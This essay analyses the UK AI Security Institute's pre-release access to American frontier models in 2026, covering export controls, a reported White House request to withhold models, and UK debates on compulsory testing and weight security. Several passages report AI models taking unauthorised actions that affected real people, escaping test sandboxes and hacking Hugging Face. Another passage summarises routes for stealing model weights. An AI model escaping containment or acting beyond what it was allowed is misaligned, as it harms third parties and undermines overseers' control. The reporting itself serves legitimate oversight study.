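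BIS tied the licence to the hardware, so it did not have to argue that renting computing power is itself an export. That fits the view that BIS's authority over remote use is doubtful. If BIS had been confident of the position it took in June, it could have required a licence for the rental.

One provision goes further and, Morrison Foerster reports, requires data centres already supplying such companies to get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". This comes close to licensing a service, although the threatened penalty is the loss of future hardware. The firm adds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements that involved remote access, so BIS has not given up the broader claim. The rule does not restrict the use of AI models, and it would not affect AISI directly because AISI is not based in any of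 the countries concerned.

### A licence for a remote test

If Parliament created a power to issue access notices, a minister could use it to require a developer to let AISI test a model on the developer's own servers. Under BIS's older advice, the developer could comply without asking the US government, at least for tests that use prompts and answers. If BIS had sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, it would need a licence, because the EAR treat organisations not incorporated in the United States, such as AISI, as foreign persons. The GOV exception would probably not remove that requirement, since it leaves controls on particular users and uses in place.

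Britain could then no longer avoid a conflict with export law by asking for hosted access. A minister might choose it as the milder demand and find the developer no freer to obey than if the notice had required a custody copy. A company could still challenge BIS more easily over hosted access. A letter that stopped AISI from typing prompts would depend on the disputed reading from June, whereas one that stopped a developer from sending weights to London would rest on the ordinary meaning of an export. Restrictions on access to activations and gradients would fall somewhere in between.

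An export control letter might be effective even if its legal basis is weak. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June letter but complied the same evening because ignoring it risked criminal penalties. HSF Kramer later suggested that companies in that position might do better to negotiate than to sue. A lawsuit can take months or years, while testers may have only days with a model before its release, so even an unlawful letter could prevent AISI from testing a model throughout the period when its findings would be most useful.

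BIS can also impose a licence requirement faster than it can grant a licence. According to Kessler, it can issue a letter without the agreement of other departments, but State, Defense and Energy review the licence application that follows. An official could therefore send a letter in an afternoon to obstruct a British notice, while one who wanted to help Britain would need several departments to agree to a licence, or Commerce to withdraw the letter.

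This problem arises only when BIS has imposed such a requirement. BIS lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and has not published a general rule that treats use of a hosted model as an export. Kessler made clear in July that BIS might do something similar again, telling the hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary framework.

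### AISI's access in June

AISI tested both models before their release. It very probably lost access to them on 12 June, but neither Anthropic nor the British government has said so publicly. The letter covered foreign persons everywhere and made no exception for allied governments. Anthropic announced that it had disabled the models for all users, and the partners that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American organisations. Anthropic might have kept testers' access under an unannounced licence, but this seems unlikely given how quickly it had to act.

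Anthropic's two statements also suggest that AISI may have been cut off. On 12 June, Anthropic named AISI among the organisations that had tested Fable's original safeguards. Its 30 June statement on the new classifier mentioned tests by CAISI but not by AISI. If AISI was cut off in between, it missed the chance to check the classifier before Fable returned to the public. Any interruption had ended by July, when AISI was testing Mythos 5 again.

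The House of Lords discussed the restriction on 16 June, while both models were still unavailable. The government minister told peers that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Peers did not ask her directly whether that access had continued, and she did not say. When one peer asked for an assurance that AISI could work closely with its American counterparts, she replied that the government was in touch with its US counterpart and was monitoring the situation closely.

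Another peer pointed out that AISI had found ways round Fable's safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had still released the model. He wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such releases. The minister answered that the government preferred to support existing regulators in each sector. A third peer asked whether ministers had sought confirmation that the US would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. The minister said it was not for her to discuss American export control decisions.

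## The September 2026 request to keep new models from British testers

By July AISI was testing Anthropic's models again, but in September it lost early access to at least one of them, this time without a legal order. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American agencies test new models first. It reportedly dropped the request in October after British lobbying. Most of the details come from unnamed officials, and only one newspaper has reported the reversal.

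### Choosing who saw new models first

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models early. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those for Daybreak, a similar programme. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House would now approve the partners through Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that it had launched the same week.

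CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official disputed their account, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful*. No statute required approval, so the official may be right about the law, but the companies' conduct fits CNBC's account better. In June OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, although its executives said that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's executive order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

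The deadline for designing that framework passed on 1 August without a public announcement. Three days later, officials met the main American developers to settle a review process that would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). This account also came from anonymous sources, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained that the country still had no "statutory, predictable process" for such reviews.

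The restriction to closed models mattered to Britain, because these are the models that AISI can test only with a developer's consent.

The developers continued to give that consent for a time. Anthropic reported in July that AISI had run cyberattack tests on Claude Opus 5. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September.

### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although similar American organisations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer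 had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but other evidence supports them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to the model, as Stan reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, names three private organisations, but not AISI, in its account of outside attacks on the cyber safeguards.

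Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and was on general release, so from 1 September AISI's staff could use the underlying model as ordinary customers. But they would have learned little about its hacking abilities, because when Fable's filters flag a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable therefore performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

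AISI also lost the chance to influence the release. In June, its testers found a jailbreak for single questions in the final version of Fable 5 in a few hours and extended it to longer attacks in about two days, according to SC Media. A developer can still fix a weakness found after launch, but customers have the model in the meantime. AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

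Anthropic has not explained the omission. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, but still let AISI test it. One possible reason is an incident during AISI's tests in July, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on. After the incident, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, and it could reasonably have hesitated to give the same testers a stronger model a few weeks later.

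That explanation does not account for why American testers, some of whom also had trouble containing the model, were treated differently. In one outside test, Mythos 5.1 escaped its restricted environment to read files, which Anthropic rated a minor incident. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had no access to Mythos 5.1, and began testing the older Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks. A policy of showing new models to American agencies first would explain both cases, although ENISA's talks were already slow.

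### The request from the White House

On 24 September *Politico* reported that ONCD, the White House's cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Citing Mythos 5.1, *Politico* said Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. It is unclear whether OpenAI did the same. Each company declined to comment to a different news organisation.

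A senior administration official told *Politico* that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The request's existence is therefore fairly well established, although both officials were unnamed and neither government has published its wording or date.

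The date of ONCD's request is missing. If ONCD made it after 1 September, the request cannot explain why Anthropic had already left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. The official's claim about every new model suggests an older policy, but the claim is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with that model first.

It is also unclear which other models the request affected. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering all three and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI in a month. Neither company confirmed this.

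The security argument for testing models in the United States first is sensible, but it is a better reason to delay a wide release than to delay a test by an allied government on the developer's own servers. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives its first users a head start, and defenders of American networks need time to fix those flaws before attackers learn of them. British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, so they also benefit from an early warning. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the White House also denied American agencies some useful findings by keeping AISI waiting.

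British ministers seem to have avoided a public quarrel. After the first reports about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle the risks alone. The *Financial Times* reported that officials privately feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

### The reported reversal

*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied it privately. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The accounts of the request had not mentioned Google DeepMind, so ONCD may have asked more companies than *Politico* knew about. Butcher also writes that the White House had "ordered" companies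 to stop sharing models, but the other accounts describe a request.

*The Straits Times* carried a Reuters story based on *The Telegraph*'s report. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The story reflected well on Narayan, who was due to warn in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. His lobbying may well have worked, but the public evidence does not rule out other reasons, such as the end of an American review.

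Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, because Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before *The Telegraph*'s story and AISI would normally have tested it before its release.

The request does not seem to have ended other cooperation. On 23 October Anthropic published its analysis of the July incident alongside a separate analysis by AISI (2026).

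### Testing of the November models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). AISI very probably tested the underlying model before then. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the system card's section numbering and includes the heading "UK AISI Testing (6.5.7)". Anthropic normally publishes a system card at launch, so the tests described there should have taken place earlier. The heading is in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as intended, so it does not show whether AISI also measured the model's hacking abilities.

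It is not clear whether American agencies tested first. The release came 29 days after the reported reversal, which left time for American and British tests either in sequence or at the same time. The 30-day head start in Trump's executive order is a maximum, so companies can agree to a shorter one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. AISI probably could have tested them before release, since the reported reversal covered OpenAI and the company had given AISI GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. That is a reason to expect that AISI tested them, but it is uncertain whether it did.

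In September The Next Web suggested judging the Mythos 5.1 omission by whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI apparently did not receive Opus 5.5 but did receive Mythos 5.2, which looks more like a temporary interruption than a settled policy of exclusion.

### Why a request was enough

No official or company has described a threat, so the companies' reasons can only be inferred. Anthropic may have agreed with the policy or thought a short delay harmless. But even a company that disagreed had good reason to comply, because it had much more to fear from the US government than from the British one.

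AISI had no legal right to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic risked some goodwill in London and a few days of bad publicity by withholding it. Defying the White House could have led to another letter like the one that had made Anthropic shut down two products in June. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations, it also said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add more domestic and international partners, so a dispute with officials over AISI might have delayed access for paying customers as well.

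A request was easier for the White House than an export control. Commerce had to name legal grounds for the June letter, and a customer challenged them in court. ONCD apparently cited no law for the request, so AISI would have struggled to find anything to challenge. The public learned of the request only because officials talked to reporters. Its informality may also have helped Britain, because the White House could drop the request without repealing a rule or admitting a mistake.

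### Would a British law have changed Anthropic's choice?

If Parliament had already let ministers order hosted access to a frontier model before its release, with heavy fines for refusal, Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and only a request in the United States. No known American order prohibited AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's servers, so the company could have obeyed the British notice and told ONCD that it had no choice. To stop the test, the White House would have needed Commerce to send another letter, this time against a close ally and on the legal theory that lawyers had attacked in June, so it might have preferred to let AISI test the model second.

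A British law could accommodate that order of testing, but it would delay the developer. If American agencies took their full 30 days and AISI then took the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests, the two reviews would last nearly two months. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after Mythos 5.1. Developers would press for the two institutes to test at the same time, which would go against what the White House had just requested.

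The case against such a law is that American officials could easily have escalated to an export control backed by criminal penalties, which a company based in San Francisco would almost certainly obey before a British notice backed by a fine. Britain would then have turned an informal request, which the White House dropped within weeks, into a formal dispute that might have lasted much longer. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Officials who think this way could see a compulsory British test as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, and Narayan might have found them harder to persuade.

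The law might also not have covered Mythos 5.1 if it applied only to products supplied in Britain, since Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. A duty on the underlying model could have covered it, because Fable 5.1 used the same weights. Anthropic might then have kept Fable out of Britain too, but it would have lost many more customers.

A law requiring only hosted access would probably have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, if the law covered the underlying model. The White House had used a weak measure and reportedly dropped it when an ally objected, which gives little reason to think it would have risked a formal confrontation over one test. Such a law would have helped much less if American officials had been determined to keep the model from Britain.

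## Britain's debate over compulsory access in 2026

Through the second half of 2026, British politicians argued about whether AISI should have a legal right to test models. By early December the government had proposed new powers over AI as part of a cybersecurity bill, but its business secretary had rejected a general law on testing models before release. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone.

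### Calls for a new power

The argument began before the White House asked developers to hold models back from AISI. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated British regulator with the power to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical skill but complained that AISI relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action.

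A power to compel access would end the reliance on developers' cooperation, but it would not make anyone act on AISI's findings. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June even though AISI had found ways around its safeguards. A right to test the model would not have changed that, because AISI had already tested it.

Later in July, AISI's testing gave both sides an argument. In 122 test runs over four days, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Supporters of a law could say that a government needs to know about such behaviour before a model goes on sale. A developer could reply that AISI should not have a legal right of access to even stronger models, because its experiments had accidentally reached real people and systems.

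In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Ten days later, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

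Ministers were by then exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Such a power would let Britain keep a dangerous model out of the country, but it would not help AISI find out whether the model was dangerous.

### Ministers' case for the voluntary system

In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that he would keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later, at the Labour Party conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

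A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even a real ban would barely affect AISI's access, because most of the models it wants to test are trained in the United States by American companies.

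Narayan (2026) made a better case in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That changed in 1833, when the government created an inspectorate, with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI is such an institution, and it has much more expertise than the factory inspectors had. But the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter any working mill, and AISI has no comparable right.

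Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also argued that diplomacy had worked. He told MPs the same day that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI, from a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

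The statement gives official support to the newspaper account of British lobbying, although Narayan did not mention any American request to withhold models. Both sides of the argument about legislation can also cite it. Britain kept or regained its access within weeks without passing a law, but ministers had to negotiate with a foreign government over access to the newest models, and the only model Narayan named came from Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London.

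### The October amendment

Narayan also told MPs that the government might add protections against AI risks to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines.

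It was unclear whether the original Bill covered AI models. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions. She wanted to find out whether the definition included generative AI models, according to her explanatory note in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* amendment papers.

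The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. But Smith (2026), in the UnHerd commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it could let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and require them to test their models. She adds that companies that refused could face sanctions.

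The two descriptions are compatible, because ministers often ask Parliament for wide powers that they plan to use narrowly. The government's stated plans were narrower than Smith's description. A week before the amendment, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) discussed identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office promised to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that the duties would fall more on power companies and hospitals than on AI laboratories.

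Smith attributes the Bill's foreign reach to its category of critical suppliers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, she argues, the model and its developer could both come within the Bill. This is plausible for an American company that sells its model to a British utility, since her explanation applies wherever the developer is based. But it does not show that the Bill reaches every AI company in the world. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would let a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier only if it supplied a regulated organisation directly and a failure of its systems could seriously disrupt an essential service.

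A developer with no British customers would not meet that test. A developer that had only posted an open-weight model online very probably would not meet it either, because a utility that downloads a file has no supplier in the ordinary sense. Smith thinks the Bill could cover open-weight developers too, which would require a much looser idea of supply than the original Bill's.

The test also fits AISI's work badly, because AISI wants to examine models before release, when no hospital or power station is using them. A regulator might be able to question OpenAI about a model that already helps run the electricity grid, but would struggle to use that model's role in the grid to demand the next one. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, the model AISI missed in September, only to American organisations.

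A regulator could exercise all the powers Smith lists through hosted access, without a custody copy of the weights. The better argument that the government could use the amendment to demand a copy comes from the 2018 regulations, which already let inspectors copy information and carry out tests at the organisations they cover. If ministers gave regulators the same powers over AI suppliers, an official might claim that weights are information an inspector can copy.

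That claim would probably fail. Inspectors have these powers to check whether an organisation is meeting its security duties, and they could check how well a company guards its weights without taking them away. A British inspector also has no authority to enter a building in San Francisco, so the company would have to send the weights to Britain, which again raises the problem of American export law. The amendment is a much more promising route to incident reports and test results than to weights.

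The government's proposals would also limit international sharing of information to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This might reassure American developers worried about where their secrets would go, although British officials could still share them with more than 30 countries.

Ministers would have to make regulations and consult industry before the new provisions could take full effect. Some peers already thought the Bill left too much to ministers. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* includes Lord Clement-Jones's proposal to remove a power that would let ministers change, by regulation, how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice. Smith made a similar complaint about the AI clause, which the government had introduced at the last main stage for amendments.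 She expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

The Bill was in the House of Lords in October, and Parliament had not passed it by 30 November. On that day the government promised to table another amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. Even if the Bill passes soon, the need for consultation will probably prevent anyone from using the AI clause against a developer until well into 2027.

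### The committee's report and AISI's letter

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority and Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, wanted the government to go further. On 13 October it took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about matters including how they work with AISI. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the protections proposed for the cyber bill against this evidence.

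The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents by companies, or action when AISI and a developer disagreed about a model's safety. Other gaps include the lack of independent checks on safety claims and of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

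The committee treated access as one part of a larger system. AISI would need access to a model before it could check a developer's claims, and a regulator would need AISI's results before it could justify stopping a release. The committee's summary did not define "model access", so its finding supports a British right to test models but leaves open whether hosted access would be enough.

The committee also wrote that most of the best models come from American and Chinese firms beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". A statutory access power would be almost useless if that were strictly true, but the largest American developers have British customers and offices, and Parliament can impose duties on companies that do business in Britain. The main difficulty would be enforcing the power against a company that preferred to leave Britain, or one that the US government had forbidden to comply.

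The report does not bind ministers, who normally have two months to respond. The AI Security Institute (2026) added to the pressure on 29 November by sending a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had it published the next day, and his office described it as a briefing on the growing risks from AI.

Burnham told MPs that day that AI development might soon involve few or no humans, which he called a tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The government's recent budget had put another £500 million into a group of projects that included testing frontier models. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but he announced no power to compel access.

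### The MI6 chief and the business secretary

The disagreement became more public on Saturday 5 December, when Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before releasing them commercially. She wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines, and her recommendations also covered open-weight models. She compared AISI's £80 million with worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, about 25,000 times as much.

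Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, replied on the BBC the next morning. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He argued that British legislation could do little to slow AI because most frontier development happens in the United States and China. He added that trying to slow it could leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself.

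Metreweli and Reynolds were partly talking about different things. She wanted researchers to see models before launch, and Business Quarter does not report that she asked for a British statute. He warned most strongly against laws that would hold back development or keep products off the market. A duty to let AISI test a model need not do either, especially if AISI tests it while the developer is doing its own checks.

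Her comparison with aircraft is useful because aviation regulators have long dealt with foreign manufacturers. British and American regulators can rely heavily on each other's safety checks, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat every test. AISI and CAISI could share checks in a similar way if both governments agreed. But each aviation regulator can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft fly in its own country, and AISI has no such power over a model.

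### The plan for the G20

Rather than have Britain act alone, Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would be based on four guardrails: humans should be able to detect and correct a model that goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes.

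AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The committee also wants to use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and has called for evidence on how Britain could do so. If the United States accepted independent testing as a common rule, developers would have much less reason to avoid Britain, and American officials would find it harder to call the tests a foreign burden.

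The plan's weakness is that it needs Washington's agreement. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so the United States could block the testing standard, or sign it and still ask developers to withhold a model from AISI. Burnham also said on 30 November that he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries. This could win support for the compact but might make American developers more anxious about who would learn of their models' weaknesses.

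Negotiations will also take time. The Manchester summit is in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Anthropic released three versions of its top models between June and November 2026, and at that pace it would release about five more before the leaders meet. AISI will have to rely on voluntary access for most or all of them. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the talks finish.

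### What delayed releases can show

People who fear losing American models can cite a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which compared the availability of models in Britain and the EU with their availability in the United States. Smith reports that the study found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction".

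These figures suggest that Britain already gets some models late, though 93% of releases arrived without a delay. They are much weaker evidence of the cause. A company may launch late because of privacy or online safety law, because it is short of computing capacity, or because it prefers to start with its home market. A percentage also counts a week's delay the same as a model that never arrives.

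The study cannot show what would happen if Britain compelled access, because it counted releases when Britain had no such power. The EU figure does not show this either. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the Commission could enforce that power only from August 2026, less than three months before Smith cited the study. The difference of four releases in every hundred therefore mostly reflects other rules and business decisions.

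The study also does not measure AISI's access. Customers can receive a model on the same day in London and New York even if AISI never saw it beforehand, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5.5. AISI can also test a model that the developer never sells in Britain. A more useful study would compare the timing of developers' European releases, and the depth of access they give to testers, before and after the European Commission starts demanding models.

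### Would compulsion put access at risk?

Reynolds's warning is most convincing for a law that keeps a model off the British market until AISI has finished testing it. Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world economy, so most developers would release the model elsewhere first rather than delay a worldwide launch. If AISI took 20 business days, and a developer released a new model every 69 days, as Anthropic did in the autumn, British customers would be using an outdated model about 40% of the time. That would seriously handicap people defending British networks against attackers who already had the new one.

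A duty to provide hosted access without delaying the release would give developers much less reason to leave Britain. The largest developers already let AISI test many of their models voluntarily, so they would lose little beyond their freedom to refuse. They might still resist for fear that dozens of other countries would copy the law. Large companies will sometimes withdraw a product to avoid a British order, as Apple did when it removed an encryption feature from Britain. But Apple faced a demand to weaken its product, whereas developers would not have to change their models to have them tested.

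The critics have more direct evidence. AISI probably lost access to important models twice in 2026, in June and September, both times because of a decision in Washington. No British law had provoked either decision, so keeping access voluntary does not protect Britain from losing it.

A British law compelling access would protect AISI against informal pressure and reluctant developers, but not against a US government determined to use export controls. Such a law might have outweighed the request in September, but not the export order in June.

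The critics are therefore right about AISI's position today. Reynolds is warning about a loss that has not happened but would be much larger, because British hospitals, banks and government departments could do without one AISI test more easily than without American models. The risk of losing those models seems low if Britain takes only a narrow right to hosted access, and much higher if ministers try to control release dates or take the weights. Reynolds has so far offered no public evidence that American companies would stop serving British customers over a test they already allow.

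## The security case against a British copy of the weights

Every extra copy of the weights gives spies another target, which would give American officials a better reason to refuse Britain a custody copy than dislike of foreign regulation. A thief has to succeed at only one site, and nobody can recall a stolen file. This argument does not depend on distrust of the British government.

The security case against a British copy is less convincing if the weights are already poorly protected in America, and recent evidence suggests that they are. The added risk then depends on how well Britain would guard its copy, and should be weighed against what AISI could learn only by holding one.

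### How thieves could take the weights

RAND, an American research institute that has long worked for the US military, published the best-known framework for protecting model weights in 2024. Its researchers identified 38 ways to steal them. For example, an attacker can exploit a software flaw to enter the network, trick an employee into revealing a password, bribe someone who already has access, or tamper with hardware before the company installs it.

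RAND also defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy victims. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most attacks by disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations.

Anthropic described its controls in a risk report in February 2026. A second employee must approve any request for the weights, staff computers run only pre-approved software, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Stolen credentials should not work from outside approved network locations. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy, which gives defenders time to notice.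 The company also listed ten controls in its August report but withheld its caveats about six of them from the public version, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

### What the developers can stop

Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, according to a *Financial Times* story of 4 December summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). On that rating, they can keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

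That is a fair complaint about the exact score, but Anthropic had already conceded in its August report that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, gave the same warning in October. Butcher reports that Irving told *The Guardian* the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from taking their models. His opinion deserves some weight because AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models.

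In July, three researchers in India from a small firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Harjas (2026) says they took control of two employees' accounts and argues, in the forum post *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. That may overstate how easily a state could steal weights, since a staff account does not normally give access to them. But a state can assign hundreds of people to the job and wait years for an opening.

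Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, said that to improve security, developers would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. The companies have also begun recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

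Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers are getting better tools faster than defenders can adapt. Anthropic is also closing off easier ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

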